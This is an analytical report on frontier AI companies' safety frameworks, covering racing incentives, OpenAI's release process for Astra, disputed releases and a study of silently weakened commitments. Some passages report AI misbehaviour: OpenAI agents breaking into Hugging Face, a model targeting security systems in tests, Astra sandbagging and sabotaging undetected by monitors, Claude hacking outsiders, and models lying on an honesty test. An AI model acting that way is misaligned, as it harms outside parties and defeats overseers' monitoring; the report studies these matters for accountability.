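If the first company expects the second to hold back, it gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by proceeding. If it expects the second to proceed, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by proceeding. Each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both could end up proceeding and getting 2 each, even though both would prefer 4. A promise to hold back if the other does can prevent this, because once both believe it, neither gains by breaking it.

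But the belief has to be quite strong. Let *p* be the probability that the other company holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A company that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will proceed, even though both companies prefer that both hold back.

Talk alone may not provide that confidence. A company that secretly plans to proceed gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival proceeds, so it also wants its rival to believe it will hold back. It would therefore make the same promise as a sincere company. A sincere company could help distinguish itself by doing something that a company planning to proceed would probably refuse to do, such as letting outside inspectors watch its training runs.

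Now suppose the reward for proceeding alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release a powerful model wins most of the customers. Each company now does better by proceeding, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other proceeds. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies proceed and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. A promise of restraint no longer works in a single round, because each company knows that the other would gain by breaking it.

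A regulator can change this by fining any company that proceeds. If the fine is worth more than 1, neither company gains by proceeding while its rival holds back. If it is worth more than 2, holding back is the better choice even when the rival proceeds.

Companies might also enforce restraint on each other, since they release models repeatedly. Suppose that once either company cheats, both proceed in every later round. The company that cheats then gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in each later round. Restraint can survive if each company can detect cheating and values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But a company might think that the first model able to automate AI research will settle the race permanently. It would then care very little about later rounds, and restraint would break down just when Anthropic's two promises about highly capable models come into force.

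Karnofsky doubts that the real situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a slowdown by one company as an opportunity rather than a warning. A pause might even help them raise money and hire. In the game, such a rival might value joint restraint at only 1, because it would be stuck in second place, and an open race at 2. The leader could not persuade this rival to hold back by promising to do the same. A large enough fine would still restrain the rival, but the rival would have good reason to lobby against it.

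His view should carry only moderate weight, because he did not name these companies and it supports a decision he had pushed for. He also acknowledged that the situation could change, and argued that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and set out a plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, both responded favourably. If they meant it, at least some of Anthropic's rivals prefer joint restraint. But they gave up nothing by approving, and it is much easier to agree that a regulator should restrain everyone than to be the first to show restraint.

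Karpf was suspicious of the proposal partly because Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The leading company gives up the most if it stops alone, but it may keep its lead if everyone stops. Rivals could therefore reasonably see the proposal as either generous or self-serving.

### Has there been a race to the top?

The "race to the top" that Anthropic wanted to start depends less on trust. Even rivals that don't believe Anthropic's promises only need to feel that customers, employees or legislators now expect them to be as careful.

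In the best-documented case of copying, OpenAI adopted two reporting procedures that it acknowledged as parallel to Anthropic's. Anthropic introduced its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted reports with nearly the same names six months later. CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, still grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

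The spread of protections against biological weapons is weaker evidence of a race to the top. In April 2025, OpenAI committed to requiring safeguards for any model that reached its High threshold. Anthropic activated its filters in May, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and activated its own safeguards in July. The order fits such a race, but OpenAI would probably have introduced safeguards when its models got close to the threshold, whatever Anthropic did.

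Competition may also push companies to loosen their safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against the company. If so, the safeguards are a costly signal, since they lose Anthropic business, and rivals are competing to be less strict, at least for customers who work in biology.

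The other explanation for the similarity is that companies copied the form of a framework because they were all under the same pressure. Dubach makes this point about regulation in *Two Anthropics*. The dates of Google DeepMind's frameworks support this explanation. The company published its first version on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, and its second on February 4, 2025, six days before the Paris summit. With the second release, Google DeepMind (2025) described the Seoul commitments as an important step towards common standards. A company responding mainly to Anthropic would have had no particular reason to publish in those weeks.

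Anthropic was one of several influences on Google's framework. Google now lists some of the work that informed it, including Anthropic's policy and compliance document, OpenAI's framework, METR's comparison, a British government paper and reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, which provides a rough test of whether other companies take their standards from it. If they do, they should have loosened their frameworks afterward. Google DeepMind published the next version of its framework two months later and mostly tightened it. It added a lower tier of thresholds, to catch significant risks before they become severe, and raised a security standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls it an improvement overall but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment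 with little outside accountability.

Google DeepMind is only one company, and it may have drafted most of the changes before February. Still, the changes count against the fear that Anthropic's revision would immediately set off a race to the bottom, and against the idea that Google DeepMind simply follows Anthropic. Most likely, Anthropic gave the industry a template and some useful procedures, while summits and the prospect of regulation gave other companies the reason to publish. The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if a rival adopted an expensive safeguard that no government had asked for, and internal documents showed that it did so because of Anthropic.

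### Amodei's defence

Amodei defended the race to the top in his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin's complaints. He listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said had cost it commercially and made AI safer. They included its support for SB 53, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and a recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

His best example was Mythos. Constantin reports that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it shared them only with selected partners who defend computer systems. Amodei thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software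 vulnerabilities.

This argument suits a company whose promises people doubt, because it relies on costs rather than words. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial and did not think any of the nine decisions was a nefarious scheme. But he thought that other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. A company that has no choice but to delay a model reveals much less about its intentions than one that delays a model it could have released profitably.

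The list also supports only half of Amodei's theory. A race to the top requires Anthropic to make sacrifices and its rivals to respond by raising their own standards, and the nine items are mostly evidence of the sacrifices. SB 53 clearly changed what rivals must do, but it did so by law, which is closer to the fine in the two-company game than to leading by example.

Mowshowitz reports that several of Calvin's complaints were about speed. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the deals, the chips and the research spending were ordinary business, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

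However, the comment is close to what Amodei believes. In the same reply, he wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company practising it is at the frontier. On this theory, Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals to improve them. A competitor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will accept some delays for safety but will not willingly fall far behind, so slowing down alone would be dangerous.

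Critics made this contradiction their main complaint in November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had joined a statement objecting that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) was less sure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but argued that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

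Amodei can point to SB 53 and his call for a slowdown as attempts to do this. His critics can reply that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn would have provided little of the enforcement that joint restraint needs, because it would have made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model.

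## Do frameworks make it easier to justify releasing a model?

A company that expects its rivals to keep releasing models has good reason to release its own quickly, but it also has to explain why that is safe. A framework helps with the explanation, because a rule about when to stop also implies when the company may go ahead. Relying on that rule is reasonable if its threshold is based on sound measurements, but if the threshold is a guess, the company may take a risk that it would have avoided without the framework.

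OpenAI's wording has become more permissive. As Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, whereas version 2 of its framework lets it release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI used to retest models with their safeguards on, a method it now calls flawed. A dangerous model could presumably have qualified for release under the old rule if the safeguards lowered its score enough.

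### From test to release at OpenAI

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, each with two thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human involvement | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
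| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

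OpenAI first decides whether a release needs assessment. Every frontier model it plans to release needs one, as do important changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further on their own data. A model that OpenAI derives from one it has already judged to be below High ordinarily needs no new safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

Staff then run automated tests. OpenAI has decided in advance what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get round the refusals, and send the group the results in a Capabilities Report. If the scores are low, the group may recommend no further action. Otherwise it can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.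 The group makes an overall judgment rather than relying on a score alone.

When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group also considers the danger that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, request more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

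The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can decide without them. The board can reverse his decision.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the decision to release a model depends on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI generally does not state how sure it has to be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework a weak commitment. One executive might want to be 99% sure and another only 70%, and both would be following the framework.

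### What the text demands

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined version 2 of the framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy or hard for its users. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate stops a car. They classified passages by whether the text demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action by the chief executive, the advisory group or the board's safety committee. To see which risks the framework covers, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from earlier research into 24 categories.

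The analysis found that OpenAI prioritizes 3 of the 24 MIT risk categories for evaluation. These don't match the three abilities OpenAI tracks one to one, because biological attacks and cyberattacks fall into the same category and self-improvement counts towards the other two. OpenAI promises research on a few of the remaining 21, but not systematic testing.

The low count is a weak criticism by itself, because OpenAI wrote the framework for the most severe harms and, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge, tests for bias, hallucination and other problems elsewhere. The count matters more if people treat a model that has passed as safe in general. Persuasion, for instance, is no longer a tracked category, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how well it manipulates voters.

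Coggins and colleagues also argue that the text encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, because version 2 dropped the low and medium levels. This argument is less convincing because, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, people had already agreed that releasing medium-risk models was acceptable, and any decent model would by then be at least medium. He still regretted the change, because the extra levels had helped him think about how dangerous a model was.

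Coggins and colleagues' most important finding is that the framework cannot guarantee that anyone will carry out a given test or safeguard, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chooses the advisers, controls their resources and can reject or bypass their recommendations. The board could step in, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would be effective, since it tried and failed to hold him to account in 2023. They also say that Altman helps to lead the board's safety committee, but their source is OpenAI's announcement of May 2024, and he left the committee that September.

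The paper's conclusion that the framework's text demands nothing follows almost automatically from its definitions. It defines a demand as something nobody can work around, and it describes the framework as materially just a PDF file. No company's policy could pass that test. The paper does find that the text "refuses" to let the advisers block the chief executive, although the sentence denying them that power is in the same PDF. That sentence is effective because he has the power to enforce it, which he would have without the framework.

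Readers also can't tell from the text whether a chief executive has ever overruled the advisers, or whether the tests took place. Staff can ignore a strict policy or follow a loose one carefully. Until August 2026, outsiders had not seen how OpenAI would treat a model that might have reached its highest threshold.

### The first Critical model

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical for cybersecurity. Its framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower response, in which the company tightened its security requirements and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

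Whether this broke the rule is debatable. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it could argue that it was specifying the safeguards as it went along. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra came out two days later. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without safeguards it considered adequate, and it never had to halt all development.

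After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It did not restart a large training run until August 28. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitored, and wrote that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research.

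The framework explains only part of this. OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the breach, which did not involve Astra. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model, says the framework required safeguards even for Astra's use inside the company, including encrypting the model and testing its behaviour before staff could use it.

OpenAI relied heavily on comparisons with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to justify releasing Astra. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but being much safer than Sol doesn't by itself make Astra safe enough to release.

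OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported one comparison that went the other way: Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors flagging it, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. This matters because OpenAI relied on both tests and monitoring to show that the release was safe. Six days later, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

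OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these weaknesses, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But on release day, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get the model "in the coming days". Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race.

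In version 2 of its framework, published in 2025, OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not promised to do so, but it released Astra under the old version, without the rules it had thought it would need.

### Disputed releases

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as High for cybersecurity. That level calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, that OpenAI began its safety report by announcing that it was activating the associated safeguards. Much later in the report, OpenAI conceded that these safeguards might not appear to meet the required standard.

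OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The critics have the better argument, though OpenAI's reading has some basis. OpenAI's list of safeguards for High cybersecurity models includes no condition about autonomy. OpenAI does mention long-range autonomy in the accompanying explanation of the risk, where it worries that such a model could bypass its monitoring. But in an appendix, it treats a lack of autonomy as something it might use testing to demonstrate, as evidence that a model is safe. If OpenAI could not test for autonomy reliably, it could not rely on the model lacking it. Its uncertainty should have counted in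 favour of the safeguards, as it had with ChatGPT agent and would again with Astra.

Google's dispute was about whether an updated model needed a new assessment. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to evaluating updates that brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

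When The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and found no reason to hold the model back. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

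The higher score on reasoning puzzles was a material increase in performance on any ordinary reading, though it does not necessarily mean that the model is more dangerous, and some of the gain may have come from the longer reasoning. As Gallagher quotes the promise, Google committed to evaluate, not necessarily to publish. It may well have kept that promise if it ran the further tests, but nobody outside the company could check.

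xAI had a numerical limit. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came later, scored 49%. The precise number made it easy to see that the first model was over the limit. It also allowed xAI to clear the second by a single point, although a model that lies in 49% of tests is hardly more honest than one that lies in 51%.

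The Midas Project made some of these accusations itself, and the companies' replies come from Gallagher's account. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists that could have settled the disputes before the models were released.

### Following the rules into an accident

In each of these disputes, the company had an interpretation under which it had complied. Barkett and colleagues think organizations often drift towards disaster by following their rules, so they doubt that more rules would be enough to stop it. They attribute the drift to commercial pressure, structural secrecy, the habit of treating past success as proof of safety, and the gradual loss of independent oversight.

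The Boeing 737 MAX is their clearest example of lost oversight. Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus without designing a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. Regulators could then certify the MAX as a variant of a familiar plane, which spared airlines expensive simulator training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. Boeing later gave MCAS more control over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns.

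Google's first answer about Deep Think resembles the argument that the Boeing 737 MAX was only a variant of an earlier plane. OpenAI's exemption for models derived from safer ones relies on the same reasoning. Reusing an assessment is often sensible because few updates make a model more dangerous, but a company under pressure to ship has a reason to see every update as minor. Oversight of AI is also weaker in one respect, because the FAA had the power to make the checks it delegated, whereas no US agency certifies AI models before release.

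*Challenger* is a looser analogy. NASA saw damage to the same part on flight after flight and grew used to it. AI models change so much between versions that a good safety record is even weaker evidence than it was for the shuttle. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that it had been confident in earlier models because they were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. Years without a catastrophe are therefore little evidence that its safeguards work.

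NASA also ended up requiring engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe. OpenAI did something similar when it went without the full safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, although it could not measure the model's autonomy. Six months later it did the opposite with Astra, restricting work on the model because it could not rule out the danger. It also treated the Hugging Face breach as a reason to stop and make changes, which an organization that had come to see such events as normal would not do.

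Anthropic's first reaction to a comparable warning was closer to NASA's. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin complained about Anthropic's letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company attributed the incidents to a "misconfiguration" rather than to misaligned goals. NASA similarly came to accept the damaged seals by treating a warning sign as a familiar problem. But Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

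An obvious objection to the argument is that Barkett and colleagues chose famous disasters. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it examined, including rail, healthcare, and oil and gas. The review helps answer the objection but weakens the prediction, because if drift is common and catastrophe is rare, finding drift at an AI company is only a modest reason to expect a catastrophe there.

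Barkett and colleagues' proposals would still improve release decisions. Safety staff could delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and someone would have to answer each safety objection in writing. OpenAI's advisers cannot delay a release on their own authority.

### Releases that companies held back

Frameworks do more than justify releases, since they can also put a company at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic activated protections against biological weapons when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and these annoy some legitimate customers and give rivals a selling point. Anthropic's policy was a major reason for the protections, because it required them for models that might be dangerous enough to need them. The policy also set the standard for how much protection was enough. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei has since given reasons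 for the protections that do not depend on the policy, citing concerning results in uplift trials and potential attempts at misuse that Anthropic blocked.

Anthropic probably decided to delay Mythos until June 2026 separately from its framework. It already had models of this class in February, the month it replaced its promise to pause with promises to delay. Those newer promises concern models that could transform AI research, and do not obviously cover a model whose main danger is hacking.

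Amodei's defence also suggests that the policy did not force the Mythos delay. He listed the delay among the decisions that had cost Anthropic money, and separately defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility. If the policy had forced the delay, saying so would have been a good answer to Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned its commitments. Government pressure may have contributed to the delay, since Semafor reports that Mythos's abilities prompted regulatory scrutiny. Anthropic's internal records of the decision would be much better evidence than these public accounts.

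If that is right, the episode is a better reason to trust Anthropic's judgment than to trust frameworks, because executives who can delay a model without a rule requiring it can also decide not to delay the next one.

### Customers and investors

Few customers can check for themselves whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Coggins and colleagues give the example of the Australian Public Service, which increasingly uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product built on OpenAI's models. An official approving such a purchase can cite OpenAI's framework and published test results. Coggins and colleagues think that would be a mistake, because the framework guarantees so little and doesn't cover most everyday risks.

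Investors may want less caution than customers do. Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the people who finance billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Hermle and Leicht predicted companies would discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though no public evidence shows that investors asked for the change.

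Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In an amended filing on November 10, it disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

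Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast was cautious, but crossing it did not require Anthropic to pause. This is because its current promises to delay also depend on how close and how careful its rivals are. Before February 2026, reaching a threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause.

The disclosure was both a warning to investors and a reason to buy, since a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull ahead of its competitors. Calvin had already complained that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, which Amodei regarded as ordinary business, according to Mowshowitz. The disclosure deserves more trust than a blog post, because American law makes companies liable to investors for materially false statements in these filings. It also protects Anthropic, since investors who were warned of a risk will find it harder to sue if things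 go wrong.

The financial figures in such a filing have to follow accounting rules. As Gallagher points out, an independent board sets those rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. By contrast, Anthropic wrote its own safety threshold and decided what would happen when it crossed that threshold.

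## Do the texts and the companies' conduct match what was promised?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it announced the change and explained it at length. Companies have also made hundreds of smaller changes to their frameworks, many of which they did not mention in their announcements. A company can also break a promise that remains in its framework, which is harder to detect because most of the relevant work happens in private. Researchers have studied both problems but know much more about the wording than about the conduct.

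### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and anything each company had published about its revisions. Only seven companies had issued a new version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted anything a company said it would do, intended to do or might do as a commitment.

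For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then looked for new commitments, which brought the total to 710. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how firmly it bound the company (for example, "we will" becoming "we may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Rewording a promise without changing its strength did not count as material.

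Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, Zhu coded the change as announced. If the company had named the general area but not the direction or substance of the change, Zhu coded it as partly announced. All other changes were coded as silent. Zhu's strict measure counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient measure does not.

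In February 2025, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September the company changed this to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development substantially "from historical rates". The new wording drops the baseline years and the example of a doubling. Read literally, it also excludes a model that could speed up AI development but that nobody has yet used to do so.

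Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats. Readers could learn from this that the definitions had changed, but not that one of them had become less precise. Zhu therefore coded the change as a partly announced weakening, which counts as silent only under the strict measure.

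### What the announcements left out

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 134 only in part and 118 not at all. The strict measure counts both groups as silent (252 changes, or 64%), while the lenient measure counts only the 118 (30%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for it, and the 64% excludes its changes.

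| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
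| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, far more than any other company wrote about a revision, but by the strict measure it did not mention 58 of the 86 changes. For example, it did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

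Anthropic had also softened its promise to pause once already. In October 2024 it replaced the 2023 wording with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The revised text still committed Anthropic to pausing training in some circumstances, and the company publicly gave up this narrower promise in 2026.

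In its original framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". None of the twelve items in version 2's change log covers this change, though OpenAI introduced the list as "key changes" and so did not claim that it was complete. Mowshowitz noticed the gaps when the new version came out, and warned readers of *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the change log.

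Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname. But Meta deleted a few words from the statement of what its framework covered, which excluded models that matched the most advanced ones without exceeding them. Copies of "version 1.1" downloaded a few weeks apart could therefore differ in which models they covered.

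### Have the promises become weaker?

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but the figure is still 70% without those 54 changes.

The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, weakenings make up a little under half of about 480 changes. Companies could fairly cite the new commitments in their defence, but some may mean little, since Zhu counts a statement that a company "may" do something as a commitment. A third of the new commitments come from a single revision by Meta.

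Neither percentage reflects how important the changes were. Microsoft, which had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, now does so at least every twelve. That counts as one weakening, just as dropping a promise to stop training would. A framework can also improve as a whole while many of its individual promises get weaker. Zhu coded 30 of OpenAI's 32 changes to existing commitments as weakenings, yet *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "clearly better", though still inadequate, because it has a more sensible structure and addresses the danger of misaligned models inside the company.

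However, the count does seem to reflect real differences between revisions. For instance, strengthenings outnumbered weakenings in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called an improvement.

### Structural secrecy or decoupling?

Companies were less open about changes that weakened their promises than about changes that strengthened them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, though in some of these Zhu had only a handful of strengthenings to compare.

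Zhu thinks structural secrecy explains why so many changes go unmentioned. The people who write a change log describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and miss many of the individual commitments that changed. This fits the large number of partly announced changes. But weakenings go unmentioned more often than other changes, which only decoupling predicts.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the gap between 70% and 52% suggests. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so companies were about as likely to leave a weakening unmentioned as a strengthening. The larger gap comes mainly from the changes they did mention, because they were more often vague about weakenings.

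Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and suggests that the people who write change logs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. If so, structural secrecy could produce the pattern, since people would be recording what they had worked on. But in that case new commitments should be announced most often, and 62% of them went unannounced on the strict measure, a higher share than for strengthenings. Internal drafts would help settle this. The omission was deliberate if the writers had a full list of edits and cut the unflattering ones, but structural secrecy is the better explanation if they never had such a list.

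### How reliable is the coding?

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for all the checks on it. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other human coded the changes independently. The models' codes matched closely on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On a sample of fifty commitments, codes from two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

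Almost all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. That is a problem for the decoupling argument, which depends on this distinction. The disagreements matter less for the overall rate, because the two models' rates of strict silence on the same sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

The lenient figure is less reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the cases on which the models disagreed, while the strict figure moved only from 67% to 64%. The conclusion that companies fail to announce most changes clearly is therefore fairly safe, but how many they omit entirely is much less certain.

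Anthropic makes the models that did the coding and also made 165 of the 392 changes. Its results are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but human coders would remove the doubt. The rate of strict silence also depends on the unit counted. It falls to 49% if Zhu treats each section of a framework as one unit and counts it as announced when the company announced any change in it. Nobody has made the same measurement for comparable documents, such as banks' risk policies, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high.

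### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a change log explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can probably satisfy both with a general statement that it has made its safeguards less prescriptive. Zhu proposes also requiring the company to list every material change and state whether it makes the framework stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Google DeepMind's threshold, the entry might read: "AI research: removed the 2020–2024 baseline. Weaker."

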